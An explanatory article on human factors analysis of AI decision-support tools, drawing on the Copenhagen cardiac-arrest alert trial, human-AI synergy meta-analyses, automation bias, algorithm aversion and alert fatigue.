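# Human factors analysis of AI decision-support tools

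## What is a human factors analysis of a decision-support tool?

A human factors analysis of a decision-support tool is a structured study of the people who will use the tool, their tasks, their other equipment, their surroundings and the organisation they work for. Its purpose is to guide the design, so analysts prefer to start before developers have fixed what the tool will do, and sometimes before anyone has decided to build it. Whether the tool runs on machine learning or fixed rules, the analysis focuses on the final decision, and the software is only one influence on it.

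### Tools that advise and systems that act

A decision-support tool gives a person information, an alert or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a white paper from CIEHF, the British chartered body for human factors, gives a simple example from an ambulance control room. Software transcribes an emergency call, flags a possible cardiac arrest and suggests a priority, and the call handler accepts or rejects the suggestion. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) gives an example from shipping. While a crew pumps liquid hydrogen fuel aboard a vessel, a model predicts whether escaping gas will pass the flammable limit 200 seconds later. Operators in the control room can then trigger safety barriers before the automatic emergency shutdown activates.

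Other systems act by themselves. Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020), in *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, analysed a future infusion pump for intensive care that would continuously measure a patient's blood sugar and adjust the insulin rate within programmed limits, without anyone's approval. A nurse supervises such a pump and has to notice when something is wrong, whereas a call handler with an advisory tool has to weigh a suggestion and choose. Analysts can study both with the same methods, and the pump is one of the better worked examples in the literature, but findings about supervision do not necessarily apply to advisory tools.

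The border is less sharp than the two cases suggest. CIEHF splits a decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing, and carrying out the choice. A tool can take over the first two entirely and still count as decision support, so long as a person makes the choice. IDx-DR, an American system, detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. A general practitioner can refer a patient on a positive result without interpreting the retinal photographs. CIEHF classes this as an autonomous decision by the device, although a doctor makes the referral. The distinction depends on whether the person has the information and authority to decide otherwise, not on their job title.

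### Human factors, usability and user satisfaction

Human factors and ergonomics are two names for one discipline. The International Ergonomics Association (IEA), the worldwide federation of professional societies, adopted its official definition in August 2000, according to FEES's *What is ergonomics?*. Under this definition, the discipline seeks an "understanding of interactions among humans and other elements of a system", and the profession applies that understanding to design in order to "optimize human well-being and overall system performance". A human factors analysis of a decision-support tool therefore studies the interaction between the user and the tool. Examining the model's accuracy or the user's skill alone is not enough. The analysis also considers both aims, so a tool that catches more illness but wears out the staff falls short on well-being.

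Usability testing is narrower than a human factors analysis. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* (Herrero, Cano and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case from a Canadian hospital that was about to buy 500 pumps. Fourteen nurses and three anaesthetists each had ten minutes' training and then worked through six generic tasks on the competing models, while evaluators counted errors and critical errors. This is a sound way to find out which pump people can program correctly, but it can't show what happens on the ward afterwards. Many pumps carry software that checks doses against a drug library, and the review reports studies in which staff used the software only 45 to 80 percent of the time. A forty-minute session with a well-prepared device will not reveal a library that lags behind current prescriptions or a policy that nobody enforces.

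A satisfaction survey is even further from a human factors analysis, because it records opinions. CIEHF cites a study in which 90 percent of the people surveyed felt that an automated symptom checker had given them useful information. That figure doesn't show whether the information was right or whether anyone made a better decision because of it.

Herrero and colleagues note that many writers now use "usability" and "human factors engineering" as synonyms. *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published in *Ergonomics*, argues that human factors properly covers whole organisations and their technology, but finds that developers have applied its knowledge most readily to interface design. A document with "human factors" in its title may therefore report only a screen test, so readers have to check what the study examined.

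### The terms of the analysis

A human factors analysis studies the work system: the people, tasks, equipment, surroundings and organisation that together produce the decision and its outcome. In *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) studied one such system in Wales. Nearly 2,000 emergency medical calls a day reach the ambulance control centre at Cwmbran, where a team of two (usually a critical care clinician and an experienced allocator) watches the changing list of calls through a 12-hour shift. On average they send a specialist team to 15 incidents a day. Their work system includes the call list, the four aircraft, the road vehicles, the operating procedures, and a staffing arrangement in which the clinicians who dispatch also work shifts in the field.

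Procedures describe work-as-imagined, which is how designers and managers suppose that people do a job. Work-as-done is how people actually do it. Sujan and colleagues found that the two differed in intensive care. The protocol required a prescription before any drug was given, but nurses sometimes gave the drug first and asked the doctor for the prescription later. They considered how risky they thought the drug was, how urgently the patient needed it, whether the doctor was available and how giving it first fitted into their workflow. This broke the rule but kept the unit running. A pump that strictly enforced the protocol would remove that flexibility, and staff would probably find a new way round it.

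The analyst can turn such a finding into a system requirement, a checkable statement of what the tool, its users' training or its host organisation must provide. Sujan and colleagues describe an infusion pump that normally requires an electronic order but allows a manual override, after which it reminds the doctor to complete the order. A tester can check this by withholding the order, using the override, and seeing whether the infusion starts and the reminder arrives.

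A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a cloud of hydrogen dense enough to burn. Risk brings in how likely the harm is and how bad. Flehmig and colleagues start from the definition that Kaplan and Garrick published in 1981, which treats risk as a set of triplets:

R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}, for i = 1 to n

Here sᵢ is an accident scenario, fᵢ its likelihood, and cᵢ the possible harms with their probabilities. In one triplet for the hydrogen example, gas escapes, the model fails to predict the build-up and the cloud ignites. In another, an operator might ignore a correct warning after a week of false ones. The formula can include both, but Flehmig and colleagues found that none of the risk methods they reviewed explicitly represents the interaction of operator, software and organisation, and that the traditional equation tends to give more weight to component failures. They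 propose an extra factor between 0 and 2 that lowers the risk when the three fit together and raises it when they do not. They support this factor with a qualitative comparison of two designs, so it is less well established than the gap it is meant to fill.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case for the hydrogen warning would have to name the port and the control room. It would need test results on how often the model misses a dangerous build-up, and evidence that operators on a normal shift can understand the warning and act within 200 seconds. If the same software were moved to a port with one operator instead of two, the safety case would need new evidence.

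Developers usually report a tool's accuracy as sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of cases needing action in which the tool raises an alert. Specificity is the share of cases not needing action in which it raises no alert. Users, however, experience the tool's positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. This depends on sensitivity, specificity, and how rare the condition is.

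The Welsh figures show how much rarity matters. Suppose that 15 calls in 2,000 needed a specialist team, and that a tool screened the calls with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent (both invented for illustration). It would flag 13 or 14 of the 15, but also about 99 of the other 1,985. The positive predictive value would be about 12 percent, so staff would find roughly seven in every eight alerts to be wrong.

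### Military origins and Bainbridge's ironies

Human factors became a formal discipline after the Second World War, and Herrero and colleagues trace its first applications to American military and space systems. Much of its early material came from aviation. In the 1940s, psychologists working for the US Army Air Forces studied why trained pilots confused cockpit controls, and attributed many of the errors to how engineers had laid them out. One of these psychologists, Paul Fitts, later gave his name to the "Fitts list", an approach to automation that assigns people and machines the tasks each does best.

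By the early 1980s several researchers thought this division of labour inadequate. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the best-known explanation of why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with process plants such as chemical works and included examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers often see the operator as unreliable and try to automate the job. They cannot automate all of it, so the operator keeps an arbitrary collection of tasks and gains two new duties, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

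Monitoring and taking over are both harder than they look. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may perform like an inexperienced one when they have to take over. Conditions are also likely to be abnormal at that point, which calls for more skill than usual. Operators also need time to build up knowledge of the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must step in suddenly has no such preparation. She also drew on vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

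If engineers installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging whether a particular decision is right, and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. Automation changes a person's job rather than simply removing it, and it can make the difficult parts harder by taking away the easy ones. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

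The takeover argument applies less directly to a tool that only advises, because a call handler who decides every call stays in practice. But in the last part of her paper, on computers that support human decisions, Bainbridge expected people who follow advice to react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and to lose practice in thinking. She cited an experiment by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. She also cited work by Ephrath and Young in which manual control was better for a single simple control task but an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulator, so help seems to be more useful when the workload is high.

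Bainbridge (1983) ran no new experiment, and the equipment in the studies she reviewed is long obsolete. Her argument has lasted because it rests on how automation changes the person's task, which does not depend on the particular equipment. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persist. The practical lesson for designers of decision support is to describe the job that will exist once the tool is in place, including checking the tool's output, and to ask whether a person can do it.

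### What "whole" means

Some clients ask for a "whole human factor analysis", where "whole" means that the analysis covers the complete work system. No single standard method has that name, and practitioners combine several techniques to cover the system.

The profession's own rules require this wide scope. *Core Competencies in Human Factors and Ergonomics (HFE)* (ed. Graf, 2021), the IEA document that sets out what every practitioner should know, rejects the division of the field into separate physical, cognitive and organisational branches. It states that attention to one without the others "is not HFE". It gives an example that fits decision support well, which is that better feedback from a machine will not produce efficient work if the shift system is badly designed and cramped working postures leave the workers constantly overtired. An analyst may still be hired to solve one narrow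 problem, but has to check that the solution will work within the rest of the system.

For the infusion pump, Sujan and colleagues mapped the existing task step by step and used SHERPA to identify likely human errors. They then mapped the future process with the new pump. A consultant anaesthetist, an intensive care nurse and a pharmacist took part, and the team interviewed ten more clinicians. Others add FRAM, which traces how normal variation in one activity affects the next. The choice of method depends on the setting and on what the design team can still change.

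*Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence* lists the complexity and impracticality of human factors methods among the reasons critics give for the field's small influence on AI so far. Wilson and colleagues concede that studying the real task is expensive for a developer, but argue that it lowers the chance of spending far more on a tool that nobody can use. They began their own study by asking whether to build anything at all. They identified three key decision steps in the Welsh dispatch process and judged the first to be the most promising place for unobtrusive assistance. This is a forecast, made before any tool was developed, but it gives developers a specific place to start.

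Whatever techniques the analysts choose, they have to establish who decides what in the work system, under which conditions, and with what help.

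## Why can an accurate model fail to improve decisions?

A decision-support tool improves a decision only if its output leads someone to make a better choice than they would have made without it. A model can be right more often than the people it advises without improving their decisions. Researchers in Copenhagen found this when they tested software that detects cardiac arrest in emergency calls. Few comparable studies exist. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Silva, Pretto and colleagues, 2026) identified 59 studies of AI in cardiac arrest in a search of the literature up to June 2025. Only three dealt with recognising an arrest or activating the emergency response, and two of those came from the Copenhagen group.

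### The Copenhagen trial

When someone's heart stops outside hospital, the dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from what the caller says and then talk the caller through chest compressions. In an earlier study of recorded calls, a machine learning model detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, with only slightly lower specificity. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the same model would help dispatchers during live calls.

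The software recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second, using everything said in the call so far. If the probability passed a preset threshold, the software flagged the call, and a random number generator assigned it to one of two groups. In the intervention group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. In the control group, the software recorded the time of the alert but did not show it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

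Between September 2018 and December 2019 the researchers randomised 5,242 flagged calls. They checked the calls against the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry and removed those in which the patient had not had an arrest. They also removed repeat calls, calls from the police and calls where someone had already started resuscitation. This left 654 confirmed arrests, 318 with the alert shown and 336 with it suppressed.

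Dispatchers recognised 93.1 percent of the arrests with alerts and 90.5 percent without. The difference was not statistically significant (P = .15). If alerts had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about 15 times in 100, and researchers usually want fewer than 5. The alerts did not save time either, as dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups. Dispatchers started resuscitation instructions in 64.8 percent of calls with alerts and 61.9 percent without, which was not a significant difference either.

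Across all the calls that the software processed, however, the model's sensitivity was 85.0 percent and the dispatchers' was 77.5 percent. The model's alert also came about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest in the intervention group, and about 22 seconds before in the control group, where the alert was hidden. Showing dispatchers the alert therefore barely changed how quickly they recognised an arrest.

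The servers were too small for the load, and the software missed a quarter of the 226,130 calls because of downtime. Blomberg and colleagues found that the downtime fell evenly across arrests and other calls, so it should not have biased the comparison, and they extended the trial to make up the numbers. But the downtime made the tool harder to interpret. When no alert appeared, dispatchers could not tell whether the model had found nothing suspicious, the call was in the control group, or the server was down.

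### Why most of the alerts were false

The model had a specificity of 97.4 percent, yet fewer than one in five of its alerts was correct. As in the invented Welsh example, the cause is rarity. Of the 169,049 processed calls, 1,110 were confirmed arrests and 167,939 were not. The published rates give the following approximate numbers:

- True alerts: 0.85 × 1,110 ≈ 944
- False alerts: (1 − 0.974) × 167,939 ≈ 4,370
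- Positive predictive value: 944 / (944 + 4,370) ≈ 17.8 percent

The general formula, where p is the share of calls that are arrests, is:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

For every arrest, there were about 151 calls without one. The model raised a false alert in only 2.6 percent of those calls, but that still meant nearly four false alerts per arrest, compared with an average of 0.85 true alerts.

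Small differences in specificity therefore matter a great deal. The dispatchers' specificity was 99.6 percent, only 2.2 points higher than the model's, but they wrongly suspected an arrest in about 670 calls rather than 4,370, and their positive predictive value was 55.8 percent. At the same sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of about 99.4 percent for half of its alerts to be correct. If one call in ten were an arrest, the existing model would have a positive predictive value of about 78 percent. A developer who tests a model on a sample with many arrests can measure its sensitivity and specificity properly and still give a misleading impression of how often the alerts dispatchers receive will be correct.

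An alert that is usually wrong can still be useful. The chance that a given call was an arrest was about 0.7 percent before the alert and nearly 18 percent after it. Whether dispatchers should act on those odds depends on the consequences of missing an arrest and of responding to a false alarm. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that if dispatchers had followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest. This would have raised the total number of ambulances dispatched by 2.7 percent. An ambulance service might reasonably accept this, since each minute of delay in resuscitation matters, but it would have to check that it had enough vehicles.

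### Why the dispatchers did no better

Dispatchers may not have trusted the alerts. In the intervention group, 2,122 of the 2,581 flagged calls were not arrests. The whole control centre received about five alerts a day over 16 months, and only about one of those was correct, so an individual dispatcher would have had few chances to see the model succeed. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* observes that the tool also did not explain how it reached its predictions. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers had not complied with the alerts and that the dispatchers should have had more training.

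This explanation is plausible, and alert fatigue is well known, but the researchers did not measure trust. Dispatchers might also have taken the alerts seriously and used the extra seconds to question the caller further before deciding. Either behaviour would produce the same recognition times, but dispatchers who dismiss alerts might need a more specific model, whereas those who stop to check them might need a quicker way of checking.

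Another possibility is that the dispatchers were already too good for the alerts to make much difference. *Outline and validation of a new dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation educational bundle* reports recognition rates of 46 to 98 percent in published studies, so the control group's 90.5 percent was near the top. Even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 percentage points. But the dispatchers' high recognition rate cannot explain why the alerts made them no faster, because they could have saved about 20 seconds.

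The researchers randomised only calls that the model had already flagged, which probably left less room for the model to improve recognition. An arrest that the software can detect from the caller's words is probably easier for a person to detect too. This may be much of the reason why dispatchers recognised 90.5 percent of arrests in the control group but only 77.5 percent across all processed calls. The comparison excluded the arrests that the model missed, where dispatchers were on their own.

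The sample was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Blomberg and colleagues had planned for a difference of 10 percentage points, based on the gap between the model and the dispatchers in their earlier study. But dispatchers in the control group recognized 90.5 percent of arrests, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points. The observed difference was 2.6 points, and a rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.6 to +6.8. The alerts may have had no effect, or may have helped dispatchers recognize a good share of the arrests they would otherwise have missed. A trial would need about 1,700 confirmed arrests in each group, around five times as many as this one had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 2.6 points.

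The ceiling, the selection of calls and the sample size explain why the trial was unlikely to find a significant improvement in recognition, but not why dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests with an alert on the screen. In *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022) suggest that false alerts and the ceiling may explain the overall result, but point out that the trial measured only outcomes and did not investigate why the dispatchers and the model together did no better. To find out, researchers would have had to watch dispatchers at work and ask them about particular calls.

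### A dispatch tool that seems to have helped

A later trial in Sweden tested a tool for a different dispatch decision, choosing which low-priority patient to send an ambulance to when two or more are waiting and only one ambulance is free. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, gave dispatchers a button that compared the waiting patients. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the software marked the patient with the highest risk score and showed in red or orange whether its confidence was high or low. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses who had assessed the patients, then sent the ambulance.

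The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient who turned out to have the worst vital signs, or if the patients tied. Dispatchers were correct in 68.3 percent of cases with the tool and 62.5 percent without it. The odds ratio was 1.28 (95 percent confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, P = .047), so the result only just reached statistical significance. The researchers stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500 because one of them had to finish a doctoral thesis. Their pilot data had suggested that the model alone would be right about 5 percentage points more often than dispatchers, so the observed gain of nearly 6 points may be partly luck. Because the outcome was a score based on vital signs, the trial does not show whether more patients survived.

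Still, the Swedish tool had several advantages over the one in Copenhagen. Dispatchers consulted it when they had to choose. Without it, they were right less than two-thirds of the time, which left plenty of room for improvement. The tool also compared patients who all needed an ambulance, rather than searching for one rare case among 150 others. The trial did not test which of these differences mattered.

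### Comparing the pair with the better of the two

Meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments, give a broader picture of how often people and AI work well together than two dispatch trials can, but their findings depend on the comparison used. Researchers call it augmentation when a person using AI outperforms the same kind of person working alone, and synergy when the pair outperforms whichever of the two does better alone. A pair that outperforms the person alone but not the AI alone therefore shows augmentation without synergy.

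*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Results were worse for decisions between fixed options than for creative tasks such as writing. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as with a decision-support tool.

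The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and participant pool for several tasks, two of which appear below.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
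|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits Bainbridge's argument that an operator has little basis for checking a computer that makes better decisions than they do.

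Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, describe the conditions for synergy mathematically. For each case, they record whether the person's own judgement, the AI's output and the final decision were right. If the final decision always follows the person and the AI when they agree, then only disagreements matter, and two equations follow from the definitions:

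- Accuracy of the pair − accuracy of the AI = P(the person rightly overrides the AI) − P(the person wrongly overrides the AI)
- Accuracy of the pair − accuracy of the person = P(the person rightly gives way to the AI) − P(the person wrongly gives way to the AI)

Synergy requires both differences to be positive. Under the same assumption, wrong overrides outnumbered right ones by 4 in every 100 hotel reviews. Right overrides outnumbered wrong ones by 17 in every 100 bird images.

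The equations also show a limit of the Copenhagen trial. The 654 calls in the main analysis were all confirmed arrests that the model had flagged, so the model was right about every one of them. Dispatchers had no model errors to correct, so they could at best equal the model. They are better than the model at recognising that a call is not an arrest, but the researchers had removed those calls from the analysis. The trial could therefore test for augmentation but not for synergy.

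Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical case studies and found what they call a "dominance trap". When the AI is much stronger than the person, the person may correct it less, which removes the pair's advantage over the AI alone. They found that synergy was still possible with some automation bias, as long as the person and the AI tended to make different mistakes. A developer who wants synergy therefore needs to know which cases each gets wrong, as well as how many.

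### More recent evidence

The 2024 results come mostly from older kinds of AI, and the pattern may already have been changing. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the same analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022–23. But the pattern returned when Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined generative AI using an almost entirely new set of studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% CI −0.52 to −0.18). The loss shrank to −0.20 when they left out unusual experiments, but remained significant.

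AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for this meta-analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A separate AI agent agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the decisions on full papers. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular tool. The analysis excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, which many decision-support tools still use.

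*AutoAnalysis* gives some clues about what helps. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. People also gained more from AI that explained its output, whereas the 2024 meta-analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these newer findings as ideas for future experiments, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways.

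The medical evidence is similar. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the pair rarely achieves full complementarity. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, and clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case themselves first. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians using language models did not consistently outperform the models alone, but described the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

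AI assistance helped in some studies. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study published in September 2026, measured how often physicians included the correct diagnosis in their top three. After statistical adjustment, they did so in 74.6 percent of consultations with AI and 62.3 percent without, a difference of 12.3 points (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). This is stronger evidence of a benefit than the Copenhagen trial provides, but it comes from simulated consultations, where physicians have no other patients waiting and have not had months to learn the tool's mistakes.

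Cancer imaging gives a less certain example. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found that clinicians had 66 percent sensitivity and 82 percent specificity without AI, and 79 percent sensitivity and 87 percent specificity with it. Both figures were higher with AI, so the clinicians were not simply calling more scans positive, but the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

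Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, argue that better algorithms and interfaces alone cannot solve the shortage of true synergy. But a tool does not always need to achieve synergy to be worth using. If law, ethics or safety requires a person to make the decision, the tool should be judged against that person working unaided, and most studies find an improvement. If the AI could reasonably decide alone, an organisation also needs to know how well it would do so. Most experiments on generative AI do not report this, and without it nobody can tell whether the person's involvement improves or worsens the decision.

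## Which human effects does the analysis look for?

The Copenhagen researchers recorded what dispatchers decided but not how they treated the alerts, so the result still has several possible explanations. Such explanations involve changes that a tool causes in what its users notice, check and practise, and an analyst looks for these effects before launch.

CIEHF's 2021 white paper sets out eight principles for AI in health care: situation awareness, workload, automation bias, explanation and trust, human-AI teaming, training, relationships between staff and patients, and ethical issues. The University of York's *Safer AI in healthcare* credits the paper with influencing BS 30440, a British standard for validating health care AI. The list mixes problems, such as automation bias, with remedies, such as training. It also has no heading for alert fatigue or the rejection of good advice, and an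 analyst has to look for both.

### Automation bias

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines two kinds of error that result from automation bias. In an error of commission, the user follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the tool did not prompt them.

Checking takes effort, and accepting the tool's answer is easier than working the problem out. *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, a position statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes how people also tend to anchor on a recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree with it, which encourages confirmation bias. A doctor who reads the tool's diagnosis first may therefore look mostly for evidence that supports it, yet feel that they have checked it.

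*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested for errors of commission by planting mistakes in AI recommendations. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

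Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored their diagnostic reasoning. The average was 84.9 percent in the group given sound advice and 73.3 percent in the group given flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of the first group's cases and 76.1 percent of the second's. The advice contained an error in only half of the second group's cases, so the group average probably understates the damage. If the whole 14-point loss in reasoning score fell on those cases, it averaged about 28 points per case.

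The trial was a simulation with no patients, and its planted errors don't measure how often ChatGPT makes such mistakes in practice. Every physician had the training, so the trial cannot show how much it helped. No group worked without ChatGPT, so it also cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an earlier simulation with 223 health professionals that did have an unaided baseline. Incorrect advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable. The tenfold figure must refer to the odds, unless the professionals were right less than a tenth of the time without help.

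Experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

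| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. Some of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped. A real product that was wrong in 30 percent of cases might also soon lose its users' trust. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, also found that more training protected residents. However, the simulation included only 20 residents and used written descriptions instead of images.

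*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people also defer more when they find the output harder to verify. Explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. This complicates the advice of CIEHF and HFES, which both ask developers to provide explanations partly to help users judge the output.

Real practice may be less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in working clinics. Researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. It did little better than chance, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial cannot show how these doctors would have responded to a plausible mistake.

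### When the tool stays silent

Errors of omission are harder to study because there is no recommendation to record. In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) propose the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe, regardless of the tool's miss rate. They expect it to grow as users come to trust the tool and to be stronger when time is short. If a radiologist misses a nodule that the software also missed, the incident report will probably record a human error and not mention the software.

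Karraz and Shahin offer a thought experiment about chest X-rays but no data, so the size of the effect is unknown. Some reassurance is reasonable when a good tool flags nothing, because the absence of a flag is real evidence. The harm depends on how the tool compares with the person.

Suppose 100 patients have a nodule, and a radiologist working alone would find 80. The tool flags 95 of the 100, and the radiologist accepts all of these flags. If the radiologist reads the unflagged images as carefully as before, they should find about four of the remaining five, for a total of 99. If they don't check the unflagged images, the total is 95, which is still better than 80. If the tool flags only 70, a careful radiologist would find about 24 of the other 30, for a total of 94, but one who doesn't check the unflagged images would find only 70, fewer than without the tool. These totals assume that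 the radiologist still finds 80% of the nodules the tool misses. If the radiologist and the tool tend to miss the same nodules, careful reading adds less.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examines how AI output affects radiology residents' classification of mammograms and their confidence in it. When residents changed their classification after seeing the output, they often said it had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. These reasons are self-reported, and people do not always know why they changed their minds.

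### Rejection of sound advice

The opposite tendency, called algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice more often than its record justifies. One cause is misjudging the tool's reliability, which can lead users to trust it too little or too much. Another is advice that conflicts with the user's intuition and gives no visible reason. Pinsky, Bedoya and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Use of artificial intelligence in critical care* that clinicians may see no value in a complex model's output in that situation. Such disagreements are also the only times a tool can correct its user.

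A randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, suggests how much good advice can go unused. Fifty attending and resident physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, using either conventional resources alone or a language model as well. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have it.

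The physicians had access to a much better source but gained almost nothing from it. This fits algorithm aversion, but the trial did not measure whether physicians rejected the model's advice. They may never have received the good advice, for example because they asked the model narrow questions instead of giving it the whole case. A designer would address rejection with evidence of the tool's reliability, and failure to get good advice with a better way of entering the case. The trial was also a simulation, so it leaves out the consequences of being wrong about a real patient.

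Clinicians' trust in AI recommendations appears to depend on how ill the patient is. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at an American hospital group, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, and interviewed 11. In the survey, 75 percent said they would trust AI recommendations for stable patients, 47 percent for deteriorating patients and 44 percent for critically ill patients. Strong distrust rose from 2 percent for stable patients to 12 percent for the critically ill.

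The survey did not compare trust with any tool's accuracy, so lower trust in high-risk cases may be sensible caution. The study used mock alerts and hypothetical patients, and only 22 of the 57 respondents had used AI in their clinical work. The researchers recruited volunteers and could not calculate a response rate. The results show how some interested clinicians expect to act, which may differ from how they would act on a real night shift.

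### Alert fatigue

Each alert interrupts the user and requires a decision. If most alerts are false, users learn to expect false ones and respond more slowly or dismiss them without reading. Ignoring alerts that are nearly always wrong can be a reasonable way to save time, but the habit carries over to the few that matter.

Alert fatigue and algorithm aversion can look the same in a log of rejected alerts. A user with alert fatigue dismisses an alert before considering it, whereas one with algorithm aversion may read it, understand it and disagree. An analyst can start to tell the two effects apart by checking how long users take to dismiss an alert and asking users soon afterwards what it said.

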